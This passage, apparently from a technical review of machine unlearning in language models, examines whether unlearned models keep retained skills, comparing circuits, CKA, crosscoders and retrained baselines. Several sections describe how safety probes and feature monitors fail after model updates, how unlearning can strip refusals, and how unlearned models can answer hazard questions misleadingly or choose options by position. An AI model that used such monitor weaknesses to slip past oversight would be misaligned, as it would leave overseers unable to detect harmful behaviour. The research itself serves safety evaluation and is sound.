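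This concerns the forgotten material, but it suggests where to look for changes in retained skills. Value vectors are the same for every prompt. If training changed them so little that restoring them had no visible effect on the targeted questions, the change probably has little effect on other questions either. Coefficients and attention outputs differ from prompt to prompt, so their changes on retained questions have to be measured separately.

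A restoration in the last layers is also hard to interpret. The restored coefficients come from a run of the original model, so they reflect everything its earlier layers computed. They can bring back an answer even if unlearning made its main change in much earlier layers. Hong and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment and found that restoring attention outputs worked partly by changing these late coefficients. The researchers take this to confirm the coefficients' central role, but the same result would occur if the last layers merely collected the effects of earlier changes.

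They predicted from the patching results that unlearning would affect the model's behaviour everywhere, including on unrelated questions. They tested this with four unlearning methods. After each epoch, they compared the model's answers with its answers before unlearning, using BLEU, which scores how many words and short phrases two texts share. The answers to unrelated questions drifted from the originals along with the answers about the forgotten concepts.

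Hong and colleagues found that the model's output changed on questions outside the target. They describe this as a significant loss of unrelated abilities, but BLEU cannot establish that, because a correct answer in new words gets a low score. If those answers also became worse, the skill was not retained. If they were still right but worded differently, the skill was retained as measured by a benchmark score, but the model had changed how it produced the answers, perhaps only in its choice of style.

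Patching on the unrelated questions would help decide between these possibilities. A researcher could take the questions that the unlearned model still answers correctly and restore the original coefficients and attention outputs, starting from the lowest layers. If restoring the early and middle layers changed nothing and only the last layers mattered, the difference would probably lie in the wording. If the score fell when one middle layer was restored and the next was left altered, unlearning would have changed the two layers together in a way that kept the answer right, as in the two-route example. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although it needs only the same code and a different set of questions.

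### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Status of the task | Comparison | Result | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning | Trained directly, in some cases after the model had mastered it | Circuit distance | Circuits moved even on examples the model already answered correctly | Distance between two samples of prompts in an unchanged model |
| Chen and colleagues, unlearning | Almost certainly the forgotten task | Circuit distance | Attention 0.84 for biosecurity and 1.25 for induction; MLP 0.57 and 0.89 | The same baseline, the original OpenBookQA accuracy, and distances for the OpenBookQA circuit |
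| *CLUE* | Forgotten and retained tasks together | Share of components in conflict | Fell for all four retained tasks | Separate comparison of each retained circuit with its original |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Forgotten inputs, with MMLU as the retained score | Activation shift outside the forget circuit | 0.138 to 0.509 in three models within a point of each other on MMLU | The same measurement on MMLU questions |
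| Zhang and colleagues | Questions about the forget set that the model still answered correctly | Key tokens in the prompt | Same focus in 24% to 70% of cases | Rate of change without unlearning, and a correction for lucky guesses |
| Hong and colleagues, patching | Forgotten concepts | Restoring parts of the original model | Late MLP coefficients recovered at least 0.8, value vectors under 0.001 | The same restorations on retained questions |
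| Hong and colleagues, behaviour | Unrelated questions, retention unknown | Word overlap with earlier answers | Fell as the model forgot the target | A score for correctness |

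## Features on retained inputs, and the retrained model as a standard

Comparing activations doesn't require the paired prompts or the separate search in each model that comparing circuits does. A researcher runs the same text through the original and the unlearned model, records the activations at one layer, and measures how similar they are. The method works on any retained text, so it covers inputs that the circuit studies mostly left out. However, activations only show what a model represents at a given layer, not which components produced that representation or what later layers do with it.

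Researchers usually describe such comparisons in terms of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that tracks some property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before".

### What a similarity score can miss

The most common score is CKA (centered kernel alignment). For each model, the researcher collects activations on a fixed set of inputs, subtracts their average, and finds the principal directions, along which the activations vary most. Each direction has a response pattern u, which lists how strongly each input activates it (scaled to length 1), and a strength λ, the sum of the squared responses before scaling. With primes for the second model, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, write the score as

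CKA = Σ λ_i λ′_j (u_i · u′_j)² / (√Σλ_i² · √Σλ′_j²), with the top sum over all pairs i, j

It is 1 when both models have the same response patterns with proportional strengths, and 0 when their patterns are unrelated.

Strong directions dominate this sum. Suppose the original model has two features with strengths 100 and 1, and unlearning deletes the weaker one. CKA between the original and unlearned models is still 0.99995. A retained skill that relied on the weak feature would have to fail or depend on other features, and CKA would hardly change in either case.

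A changed readout doesn't affect CKA in the layers below it. In the GPT-2 small example, the residual stream at the second "John" could still carry the identity and position of the repeated name after the S-inhibition heads stopped reading the position. CKA at that layer would be 1 even though the rule had changed.

Dolgova and colleagues' experiments, which use image classifiers, contain an extreme case. A method called influence unlearning left the features close to the original's, and the classifier still recognised 100% of the images it was supposed to forget. When the researchers froze those features and trained a new final layer on the retained images alone, accuracy on the forgotten images was 0%. The features were the same both times, and only the readout differed. (The new layer had never seen an example of the forgotten classes, so it had no reason to predict them.)

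A low CKA score can also mislead, because stretching some activation directions more than others lowers CKA even if later weights undo the stretch. Rotating all the activations, which later weights can also undo, leaves CKA at 1. In a model with 100 equally strong features, making one feature ten times as large and dividing the weights that read it by ten lowers CKA to 0.20 without changing what the model computes.

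### CKA in unlearned language models

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured layer-by-layer similarity (CKA) in two language models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on text from the forget set, retained text and unrelated text. They tested six unlearning methods: gradient ascent alone and with each of two retain losses, NPO with and without a retain loss, and training on random labels.

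CKA stayed near 1 after gentle unlearning, but it fell sharply in the deeper layers after unlearning with a high learning rate or a long series of removal requests. Further training could not fully restore it.

The curves Xu and colleagues show in the main text come from gradient ascent without a retain loss, which seldom leaves a retained skill to study. After 100 successive requests at the lowest learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on the retain set had fallen from 65.5% to 14.4%. Brief relearning brought it back to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues class such cases as reversible. In their account, the score collapses while the features largely survive, because small changes near the output are enough to disrupt the answers. If so, high CKA does not guarantee that the model still performs the task.

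Single removal requests come closer to the case of interest. At the lowest learning rate, NPO and random labels lowered accuracy on the retain set by less than one point, and Xu and colleagues report that the representations barely changed. But accuracy on the forget set also fell by less than three points, from 78.9%. With so little forgotten, there was little to cause rerouting. Gradient ascent with a cross-entropy retain loss is a better example, because at the highest of the three learning rates it lowered accuracy by 10 points on the forget set and 2 points on the retain set.

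The similarity scores were almost the same whichever text was used. Unlearning may change a model's representations on all inputs, including those it should leave alone. Or CKA may depend so heavily on a few strong directions, which most text activates, that it can't detect a change specific to one topic. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

Xu and colleagues also computed the cosine between the two models' first principal directions. Unlike CKA, this score falls under a rotation, but it covers only one direction. Both scores fell under strong unlearning.

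### Features that appear to belong to one model

A crosscoder breaks the comparison down into individual features. Its encoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and turns them into one sparse list of numbers f_j, most of which are zero. Two decoders then rebuild each model's activations from that list:

original activation ≈ Σ f_j · d_j

unlearned activation ≈ Σ f_j · d′_j

Each entry j, called a latent, has one activation shared by both models but a separate vector in each, d_j in one and d′_j in the other. If d′_j is much shorter than d_j, the feature seems to have faded. If the two vectors have similar lengths, the models share the feature.

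This rule can invent differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, with its chat-tuned version. The original crosscoder design kept the list sparse by adding a penalty of f_j · (‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖) for each latent. Minder and colleagues identified two errors that follow from it:

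- *Complete shrinkage.* When a feature is weaker in one model, the penalty can push its vector there to zero, although the feature still contributes to that model's activations.
- *Latent decoupling.* The crosscoder may use different latents for the same concept in the two models. One shared concept then looks like two, each belonging to one model. The researchers found pairs of this kind whose vectors pointed in the same direction.

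To detect these errors, they calculated how much of each seemingly chat-specific latent would best fit the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a feature the base model lacks and near 1 for one it has to the same degree. By this test, most of the 3,176 latents that the original design assigned only to the chat model were not specific to it.

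A variant called BatchTopK largely avoids both errors. Instead of penalizing vector lengths, it keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text. Its model-specific latents also had causal effects. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as all its latents did.

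These errors would be serious in a study of unlearning. Complete shrinkage would make a weakened feature look erased. Latent decoupling would make it look as if a new feature had replaced an old one when the concept had not changed, and a researcher could easily mistake this for rerouting.

### Predicting side effects from faded features

*Reviving Your MNEME* uses a BatchTopK crosscoder to study unlearning. The researchers used RMU to remove hazardous WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B and from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on the hazard questions fell to about 30%, while the general ability score stayed at about 52%. They then trained a crosscoder on layer 14 of each original model and its unlearned version, using roughly 200 million tokens of general text that included neither the forget set nor the test questions. Each crosscoder had around 100,000 latents and explained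 over 95% of the variance in the activations.

As unlearning became stronger, the vectors generally got shorter, which the researchers take as a sign that features of the original model were being suppressed or removed. A larger language model wrote a description of each latent based on the texts that activated it most, and another step reduced the description to a subject label. The researchers compared these labels with the MMLU subjects on which the unlearned model had got worse.

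The crosscoder's predictions were 96% accurate for the smaller Llama, 98% for Zephyr and 92% for the larger Llama. Picking subjects at random gave 47%, and GPT-4o did much worse than the crosscoder when asked to guess which subjects the models would get worse at.

These figures are hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. Almost any school subject will match some of the 100,000 latents, so a method could name every damaged subject by naming nearly all subjects. For unlearning, the researchers report only accuracy. In a related experiment on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, they also report precision and recall. Accuracy there was 92.2%, but recall was only 63.0%, so the method missed over a third of the affected subjects. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. In the abstract, they also claim that retraining on texts that strongly activate the changed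 features partly reverses the side effects. That would be causal evidence, but the paper presents no experiment testing it.

A subject whose features faded while its score held would count as a false alarm in this study, but it would also be a good candidate for rerouting, because the model still answers correctly without the features it seemed to use. The crosscoders have already produced the data needed to list such subjects, and a researcher could then compare the two models' circuits for them.

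Even a perfect crosscoder would miss some kinds of rerouting. If a new name mover head writes "Mary" into the residual stream in the same direction as the old head did, the latent for "Mary" looks the same in both models. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

### Which mechanism an unlearned model should have

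So far the original model has served as the standard, so that any change in how a retained skill works counts as a departure. The strict definition of unlearning uses the retrained model instead. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) sets out this definition, which dates from work on deleting individual training examples. In its formal version, the following must hold for every set T of possible models, and also with the two probabilities exchanged:

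P(unlearning produces a model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining produces a model in T) + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce each model with the same probability. Small positive values allow a small difference.

The definition constrains mechanisms because T can be any set of models, such as those that solve IOI with the repetition rule. If 30% of retrained models used that rule, about 30% of unlearned models should use it too. The IOI circuit's size varies even when only the random seed changes, so it would be pointless to require an unlearned model to use the same heads as one particular retrained model.

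By this standard, which *Position* also adopts, low scores on hazard questions and steady scores on MMLU don't show that a model has unlearned anything. A model that refuses to answer hazard questions meets both conditions without resembling a model that never saw the data. Likewise, an unchanged score on a retained skill could come from a mechanism that retraining would have produced or from one that it wouldn't.

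Other work applies the standard to activations as well as outputs. *RULER* (2026), which mainly studies models that classify tabular data, requires an unlearned model to match the retrained one in both. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares representations in the layer before the output and uses the whole distribution of retrained models as its reference for correct forgetting.

The retrained model is the wrong standard for forgotten material when the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* notes that a retrained model may still get forgotten examples right by generalising from the rest of its data, in which case the standard requires the unlearned model to get them right too. That is acceptable when the aim is to honour a request to delete someone's data, but not when it is to make a model unable to help build a weapon. With the latter aim,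 it is also unclear why the retrained model should be the right standard for everything else.

### Deletion can favour a feature the original never learned

Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which the two standards give different results. The standards would mostly give the same results for retained skills if deleting data only removed features. Each example in the constructed case has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of information about that label. The first is a shortcut, a single number that always has the label's sign. The second is a pair of numbers whose product has the label's sign in the retained data and the opposite sign in the forget set.

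The forget set can be arbitrarily small. If it is 1% of the data, its pairs of numbers are about ten times as large as those in the retained data. Its influence on training then exactly cancels that of the other 99%, so a model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Deleting the forget set removes this cancellation, and a model retrained on the remaining 99% comes to rely on the product of each pair. The shortcut's share of the retrained model's features shrinks towards zero as training continues.

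Both models classify the retained examples correctly, but with different mechanisms. An unlearning method that kept the original mechanism intact would fail the strict standard, which here requires the model to learn something new.

Dolgova and colleagues also worked out what some common methods do in this setting. Training on random labels for the forget set, with or without further training on the retained data, ends with a shortcut (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the product feature, where ε is the share of data deleted. For ε = 0.01, this ratio is about 50, compared with zero after retraining. Gradient ascent on the forget set eventually reaches the retrained model's balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

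This case is artificial because the cancellation is exact. It proves that a small deletion can change which features training favours, but it doesn't show how often that happens with real data.

### Equal outputs and one gradient step

A difference in features may seem unimportant if the outputs agree. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the agreement can be fragile. They consider two models whose outputs are linear in their last-layer features, f(x) = Wᵀφ(x), and which agree on a set of inputs. Both models then take one gradient step of size η on the same example x_i, changing only the final matrix W, which they call the head. Since the outputs agree, the gradient g_i of the loss with respect to the output is the same for both. The step changes each model's output on another input x_j by

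−η · g_i · (φ(x_i) · φ(x_j))

The last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap in that model's features. If this overlap differs between the models, their outputs now differ too. The squared output differences, each divided by η²‖g_i‖² and summed over all pairs of inputs, equal the squared distance between the two models' tables of overlaps. The outputs can stay equal after every possible single-example step only if the tables are identical.

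In a small example, model A represents two inputs with separate features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its head adds the feature values. Model B represents both inputs with a single feature of value 1. Each model outputs 1 on both inputs. Both models then take a step that raises the output on the first input to 1.5. The output on the second input stays at 1 in model A, where the inputs' features don't overlap, but also rises to 1.5 in model B, where they overlap completely.

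The proof also holds for an original and an unlearned model that agree on retained text, since it doesn't require either model to be retrained. A language model's logits are also linear in its normalised final stream, so a researcher could take one training step on the final matrix of both models, using a retained example, and check whether their answers diverge on other inputs.

As a test for rerouting, this would have two weaknesses. Doubling all the features and halving the head leaves the mechanism unchanged but makes every overlap four times as large, so the models separate after one step. The test could also miss real rerouting. If the rerouted skill writes the same vector into the final stream as the original circuit did, the overlaps are equal and the step does not distinguish the models. This happens in the two-route example, because only the sum of the two routes reaches the output.

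### Missing and extra features after eight methods

Dolgova and colleagues tested which features unlearning preserves in practice. To allow for differences between random seeds, they trained 20 models of each kind, took each model's strongest principal directions, and grouped those with similar response patterns. They counted each group as one feature, with a strength w equal to the average λ of its members.

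For every feature of a reference group of models, they then looked for the best match in a second group. If ρ is the highest correlation they found and γ is the level at which a match counts as full, the penalty is

d = √(1 − min(1, ρ/γ)²)

and the discrepancy is the length of the list of all w·d, divided by the length of the list of all w. It is 0 when the second group has every reference feature and 1 when it has none. Suppose there are two features with strengths 3 and 1. Losing the weak one gives 0.32, and losing the strong one gives 0.95.

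The discrepancy measures which features the unlearned models lack when the retrained models are the reference, and which extra features they have when the unlearned models are the reference. CKA combines missing and extra features into one number. The discrepancy is a lenient measure because it counts a feature as present if any one of the 20 models has it, and it ignores changes in strength alone.

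The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The researchers deleted 20 classes, one from each of 20 broader groups such as flowers. To test how well the features served another task, they froze each model's features, trained a new head to recognise 102 kinds of flowers, and measured the missing features on those images. One deleted class was a kind of flower, so the new task was related to the unlearning target, but retraining without the deleted classes did not lower accuracy on the new task.

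| Model | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on forgotten images | Missing features on flower images | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 90.3% |
| Original | – | – | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 100.0% | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 94.9% | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
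| Fine-tuning on retained images | 94.1% | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| AMUN | 93.7% | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labels | 93.3% | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Seven of the eight methods made the model forget, and the seven resulting models all lack more of the retrained model's features than the original model does. On the flower images, unlearning therefore moved the features away from both possible standards, the original model and the retrained one. Leaving these features untouched would have been better by either standard, although the two standards disagree in the constructed case.

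Scores on the usual tests were a poor guide to how closely a method's features matched the retrained model's. Representation unlearning came closest to the retrained model on accuracy, with an average gap of about one point across retained, forgotten and test images. But its features on the forgotten images differed from the retrained model's more than any other method's did.

Flower accuracy fell as the number of missing features rose, with NegGrad+ as the main exception. More general damage to the model would produce the same pattern, so Dolgova and colleagues also took the responses of missing features from the retrained model and added them to the unlearned model's features. This recovered much of the lost accuracy in the four methods they tested, while adding random features did not have the same effect. The result shows that the missing features carry useful information. It is weaker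 evidence that their absence caused the loss, because features from a better model might help even if the unlearned model already had them. A fairer control would be to add features from the retrained model that the unlearned model already had.

Other image experiments gave similar results, with some variation. In one, the researchers deleted only photographs of sea animals with blue borders and plants with green borders, 4.6% of the training data, and the methods again produced models with quite different features. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, most unlearned models stayed close to the original.

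The choice of retrained model matters too. For ViT-Tiny, retrained models had a higher CKA with each other than any unlearned model had with them. For ResNet-56, another image network, retrained models resembled each other much less, and AMUN matched a given retrained model about as well as a second retrained model did. One likely reason is that every ViT-Tiny in the main experiment started from the same pretrained weights, so retraining repeated only the last stage of training. Two language models trained from scratch would have no such common starting point. Their similarity to each other would limit how closely an unlearned model could be expected to match either one, but almost nobody can afford to measure it.

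### Where the two standards agree

For parts of a language model that serve many facts, we can reason about the retrained model without training it. Guo and colleagues described lookup and extraction stages for athletes' sports. If Gemma-7B were retrained without any text about basketball players, it would have no basketball facts to look up. But it would still be trained on text about thousands of footballers and golfers, so it would still learn to extract a sport from the residual stream and name it.

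The retrained model should therefore have a working extraction stage, as the original does. Either standard is then a reason to leave that stage alone and unlearn by changing the lookup. A researcher could test whether the extraction stage works by taking a model that never learned an athlete's sport, inserting the representation of the sport at the athlete's name, and checking whether the model gives the right answer. The inserted representation would have to suit the receiving model, since two separately trained models may encode the same sport in different directions.

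The argument requires only that the retrained model can do extraction, not that it uses the same heads. It is weaker for a skill that the model learned mainly from the forget set, because the retrained model would perform that skill worse or not at all. It also depends on finding the boundary between the two stages, which may lie in different layers for different prompts. A fixed set of trained layers could then include part of the readout for some facts. Choosing the layers separately for each input, as *TULIP* (2026) does, might avoid this.

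## What a changed mechanism means for safety claims

Whichever model serves as the standard, a developer who releases an unlearned model makes claims about it that go beyond its test scores. Five of them depend on how the model works inside:

- The edit touched only its target.
- Retained skills hold outside the benchmark.
- Evaluations from before unlearning still apply.
- Probes and feature monitors fitted to the original model still work.
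- Retained behaviour, including refusals, survives later fine-tuning or compression.

Each safety claim extends a limited set of measurements to cases nobody measured. This extrapolation is more reliable if the model still works as it did before unlearning.

### The edit touched only its target

*SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines preserved utility as the ability to respond accurately to any input outside the forget set. This definition concerns the model's answers, so a model can meet it even if its retained skills now run on different circuits. But a benchmark can sample only a small fraction of the inputs the definition covers.

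A stricter version of the claim, that nothing else in the model changed, is almost certainly false for methods that train weights. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can distinguish unlearned models from the originals by their outputs, across several models, methods and types of prompt. Detection was nearly perfect when the classifiers used hidden activations instead. This shows that unlearning has widespread effects, but it doesn't show that retained skills are damaged, because the consistent difference a classifier needs could be a harmless change in phrasing.

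*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained to stop refusing requests about one concept became misaligned in other domains too. The effect was larger where the concepts overlapped more in the model's representations. Adding a cross-entropy retain loss on data from the affected domains largely restored alignment. That remedy works only for domains the developer thought to check, and it does not require the old mechanism to return. These models unlearned refusal, so unlearning hazardous facts may affect other domains less.

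### Retained skills outside the benchmark

Benchmarks usually test forget and retain questions separately, but real questions can mix the two. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested such mixtures in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They started with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. Each test prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A retrained model answered the retained question correctly and made up an answer to the other.

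Unlearned models did worse. A model trained to prefer refusals over the forgotten answers often refused the whole prompt, although it did well when asked the retained question alone. A model trained with gradient ascent was more stable, but its answers to retained questions were weaker to begin with.

Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the biosecurity forget set. They excluded questions worded with "not" or "except", for which the new option might be correct. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The same change lowered the accuracy of the RMU-unlearned model by 28%, to near guessing.

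*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* repeats this test with nine methods. RSV is the RMU variant that adds a random vector to the original activation, and adaptive RMU scales its target to the activation's size. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal over the forgotten answer, and SimNPO is a simplified NPO. KL and MSE (the squared difference in log-probabilities) are the retain losses. The last column shows models trained with the paper's remedy, which adds random noise to the frozen model's activations on retained text before using them as targets.

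| Model | MMLU | MMLU with the forget-set term | The same, with noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| RSV | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| NPO + KL | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO + KL | 53.7% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9% | 33.3% | 41.9% |
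| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9% | 31.2% | 52.5% |

The nine unlearned models score within about three points of each other on ordinary MMLU, but spread over 24 points with the added term. Neither retain loss protects better in general, since MSE did better with NPO and KL did better with DPO. RMU lost much less accuracy here than in the earlier test, perhaps because the settings differed. The paper also reports that accuracy on the altered questions tends to fall as c, the length of RMU's random target vector, increases.

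These are the clearest failures of retained skills outside a benchmark, but they do not show that the skills moved to different circuits. RMU replaces the residual stream at forget-set tokens with a meaningless vector. An attention head that compares the four answer options still reads from the position that now holds that vector. The original circuit could therefore be fully intact and still fail because one of its inputs is corrupted.

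The paper models the disturbance in this way, as random noise of variance η in the stream. If the remedy uses noise of variance ν, the probability that the term no longer raises the model's loss is approximately

P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + r))

where r compares how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the stream with and without the term. For η = ν and r = 1, P is 0.35. Since it can never exceed one half, this is a weak guarantee, and the measured recovery in the table is better evidence for the remedy. The recovery is also uneven, from 3 points for NPO with MSE to 31 for DPO with MSE.

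A defender of behavioural testing can point out that researchers found these failures by asking new kinds of questions, without analysing circuits. Good questions can also expose a change of mechanism, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed on the forgotten task. The researchers added a fifth option, "I don't know", to hazard questions, and models unlearned by gradient-ascent methods chose it often. The models chose the fifth option about as often when its text was replaced with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, an NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model had learned to prefer the last position rather than to choose "I don't know" when it lacked the answer.

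It is hard to know which questions to test, because an average score hides failures on rare ones. If one question in a hundred contained a forget-set term and RMU's accuracy on those fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, the overall score would drop by only 0.1 points. Evaluators who know how RMU acts on the residual stream have a reason to test those questions separately.

### Evaluations from before unlearning

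A safety evaluation tests a model on a sample of prompts to predict how it will behave on others. Results from before unlearning are still informative if unlearning leaves the relevant mechanism unchanged. If the mechanism changes, the model may behave as it did before on the sampled prompts but differently on others.

For some methods, repeating the evaluation after unlearning gives nearly the same result. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, the original model scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the RMU model scored 38.6%. Scores across the nine methods ranged from 34.2% to 43.3%, so the original model's score would have been a poor estimate for some of them. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, all scores were between 44% and 46%. Random guessing would score about 50% because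 the task has two possible answers, so these results are little help in judging whether the skill survived.

Gu and colleagues measured honesty on retained material in two ways. Agreement is the share of its own answers that a model endorses when asked to check them. Robustness is the share of questions it answers correctly despite misleading examples in the prompt.

| Model | Agreement | Robustness to misleading examples |
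|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.9% | 53.4% |
| RMU | 89.6% | 51.6% |
| BLUR | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| ME+GD | 91.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU, then training to answer "I don't know" | 83.0% | 67.5% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 91.0% | 71.4% |

BLUR and ME+GD also disrupt the model's internal features on forget-set text. ReVa, the researchers' own method, moves the activations on that text towards a direction they extracted from refusals. RMU roughly preserved both agreement and robustness. ME+GD raised agreement by almost 4 points but lowered robustness by almost 7, so a developer who repeated only the agreement test would have missed the decline. The comparison gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

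Refusing dangerous biology requests is one of the retained behaviours most exposed to unlearning, because the model has to perform it on text that resembles the forget set. A retain set of encyclopedia articles does not protect this behaviour, and RMU's forget loss acts directly on the activations that a refusal mechanism would use.

Published measurements of refusals to harmful requests before and after ordinary hazardous-knowledge unlearning are hard to find. Gu and colleagues found refusals or admissions of ignorance in 1.9% of the original model's answers to open-ended hazard questions and 1.4% of the RMU model's. Because the original model hardly ever refused these questions, this comparison can't show whether unlearning weakens refusals. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that a variant of unlearning removed refusals of harmful instructions when the researchers deliberately targeted refusal.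 This shows that this kind of training can remove refusals, but doesn't establish that training on a biology forget set would affect them.

It may matter less that a model stops refusing dangerous questions if it no longer has the dangerous knowledge. But it can then give a fluent false answer where it used to decline. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model unlearned with RMU made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks.

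The practical response is to repeat the evaluations on the unlearned model, which requires no assumption about its mechanism. Automated tests cost little to repeat, so the argument for carrying over old results is strongest for expensive studies, such as trials with human participants or long expert testing. Among these, findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability should carry over better than findings that a safeguard works, since unlearning seldom aims to add abilities. However, *Beyond Forgetting* also describes a variant that improved the model's learning from examples in the prompt on four tasks.

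### Probes and feature monitors

A monitor is often a linear probe that reads a model's activations and flags, say, harmful requests. Rerouting can break the probe without changing any of the model's answers, by moving the information to a direction or layer that the probe does not read.

None of the transfer studies below used an unlearned model, and the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The table combines all twelve kinds of update.

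| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Share of cases that fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes (the refusal probe) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

The type of update mattered even more. Quantization produced drops of this size in at most 3.3% of cases, LoRA in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations and recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but had moved. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which requires no labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

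Other studies found that probes transfer well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests trained on four base models kept a similar AUC on the chat and reasoning models derived from them, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests rotated by up to 35 degrees. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested truthfulness probes on the chat version of Mistral-7B. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model was 95.8% accurate, compared with 95.9% for one trained on the chat model. On translations and inventors, the base model's probe was slightly better.

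A rotation need not harm a probe much, because a probe that is 35 degrees off still captures cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the two classes. If the classes are bell-shaped and 3 standard deviations apart, with equal spread in all directions, the AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.96.

A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and AUC does not depend on which one is chosen. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds at which probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version. In the first of two phases, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

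If the scores of harmless prompts followed a bell curve, moving them all up by 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause that rise. If the harmful prompts' scores also moved up by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would not change. Shire and Kim restored the intended rate in all nine first-phase comparisons by choosing a new threshold on harmless prompts, without new labels.

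For an unlearned model, the effect on a probe depends on which layer it reads. If RMU trains three layers, a probe below them receives the same activations as before on every text. A probe at the target layer should also work on retained text, apart from small shifts that require a new threshold. On hazardous text, where developers most need the monitor, the activations at that layer move towards one random vector, so a misuse probe's output would depend on how that vector happens to line up with the probe's direction. This prediction follows from the loss and would take only a few hundred prompts to test.

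Monitors built on individual features can also fail, because a feature can fade while the skill survives. Such a monitor would stop raising alarms even though the model's behaviour had not changed. MNEME uses crosscoders to look for features that change in this way.

### Later fine-tuning and compression

Developers and users often modify a model after its release. Two models that behave alike can respond differently to the same modification, as the one-gradient-step theorem shows for training on a single example. Compression can also affect them differently. Suppose a compression method deletes every route weaker than 0.5 in the two-route example. The original model has only one active route, of strength 1, so it loses nothing. The unlearned model loses its second route, and the retained answer falls from 0.969 to 0.656.

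Research on models trained to refuse, rather than unlearned models, makes this risk plausible. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse harmful requests, and found that the method affected how the models computed refusals. No method produced refusals that were spread over many components, did little harm to general ability and were easy to correct with small edits. The same visible behaviour can therefore depend on a few fragile components or on many.

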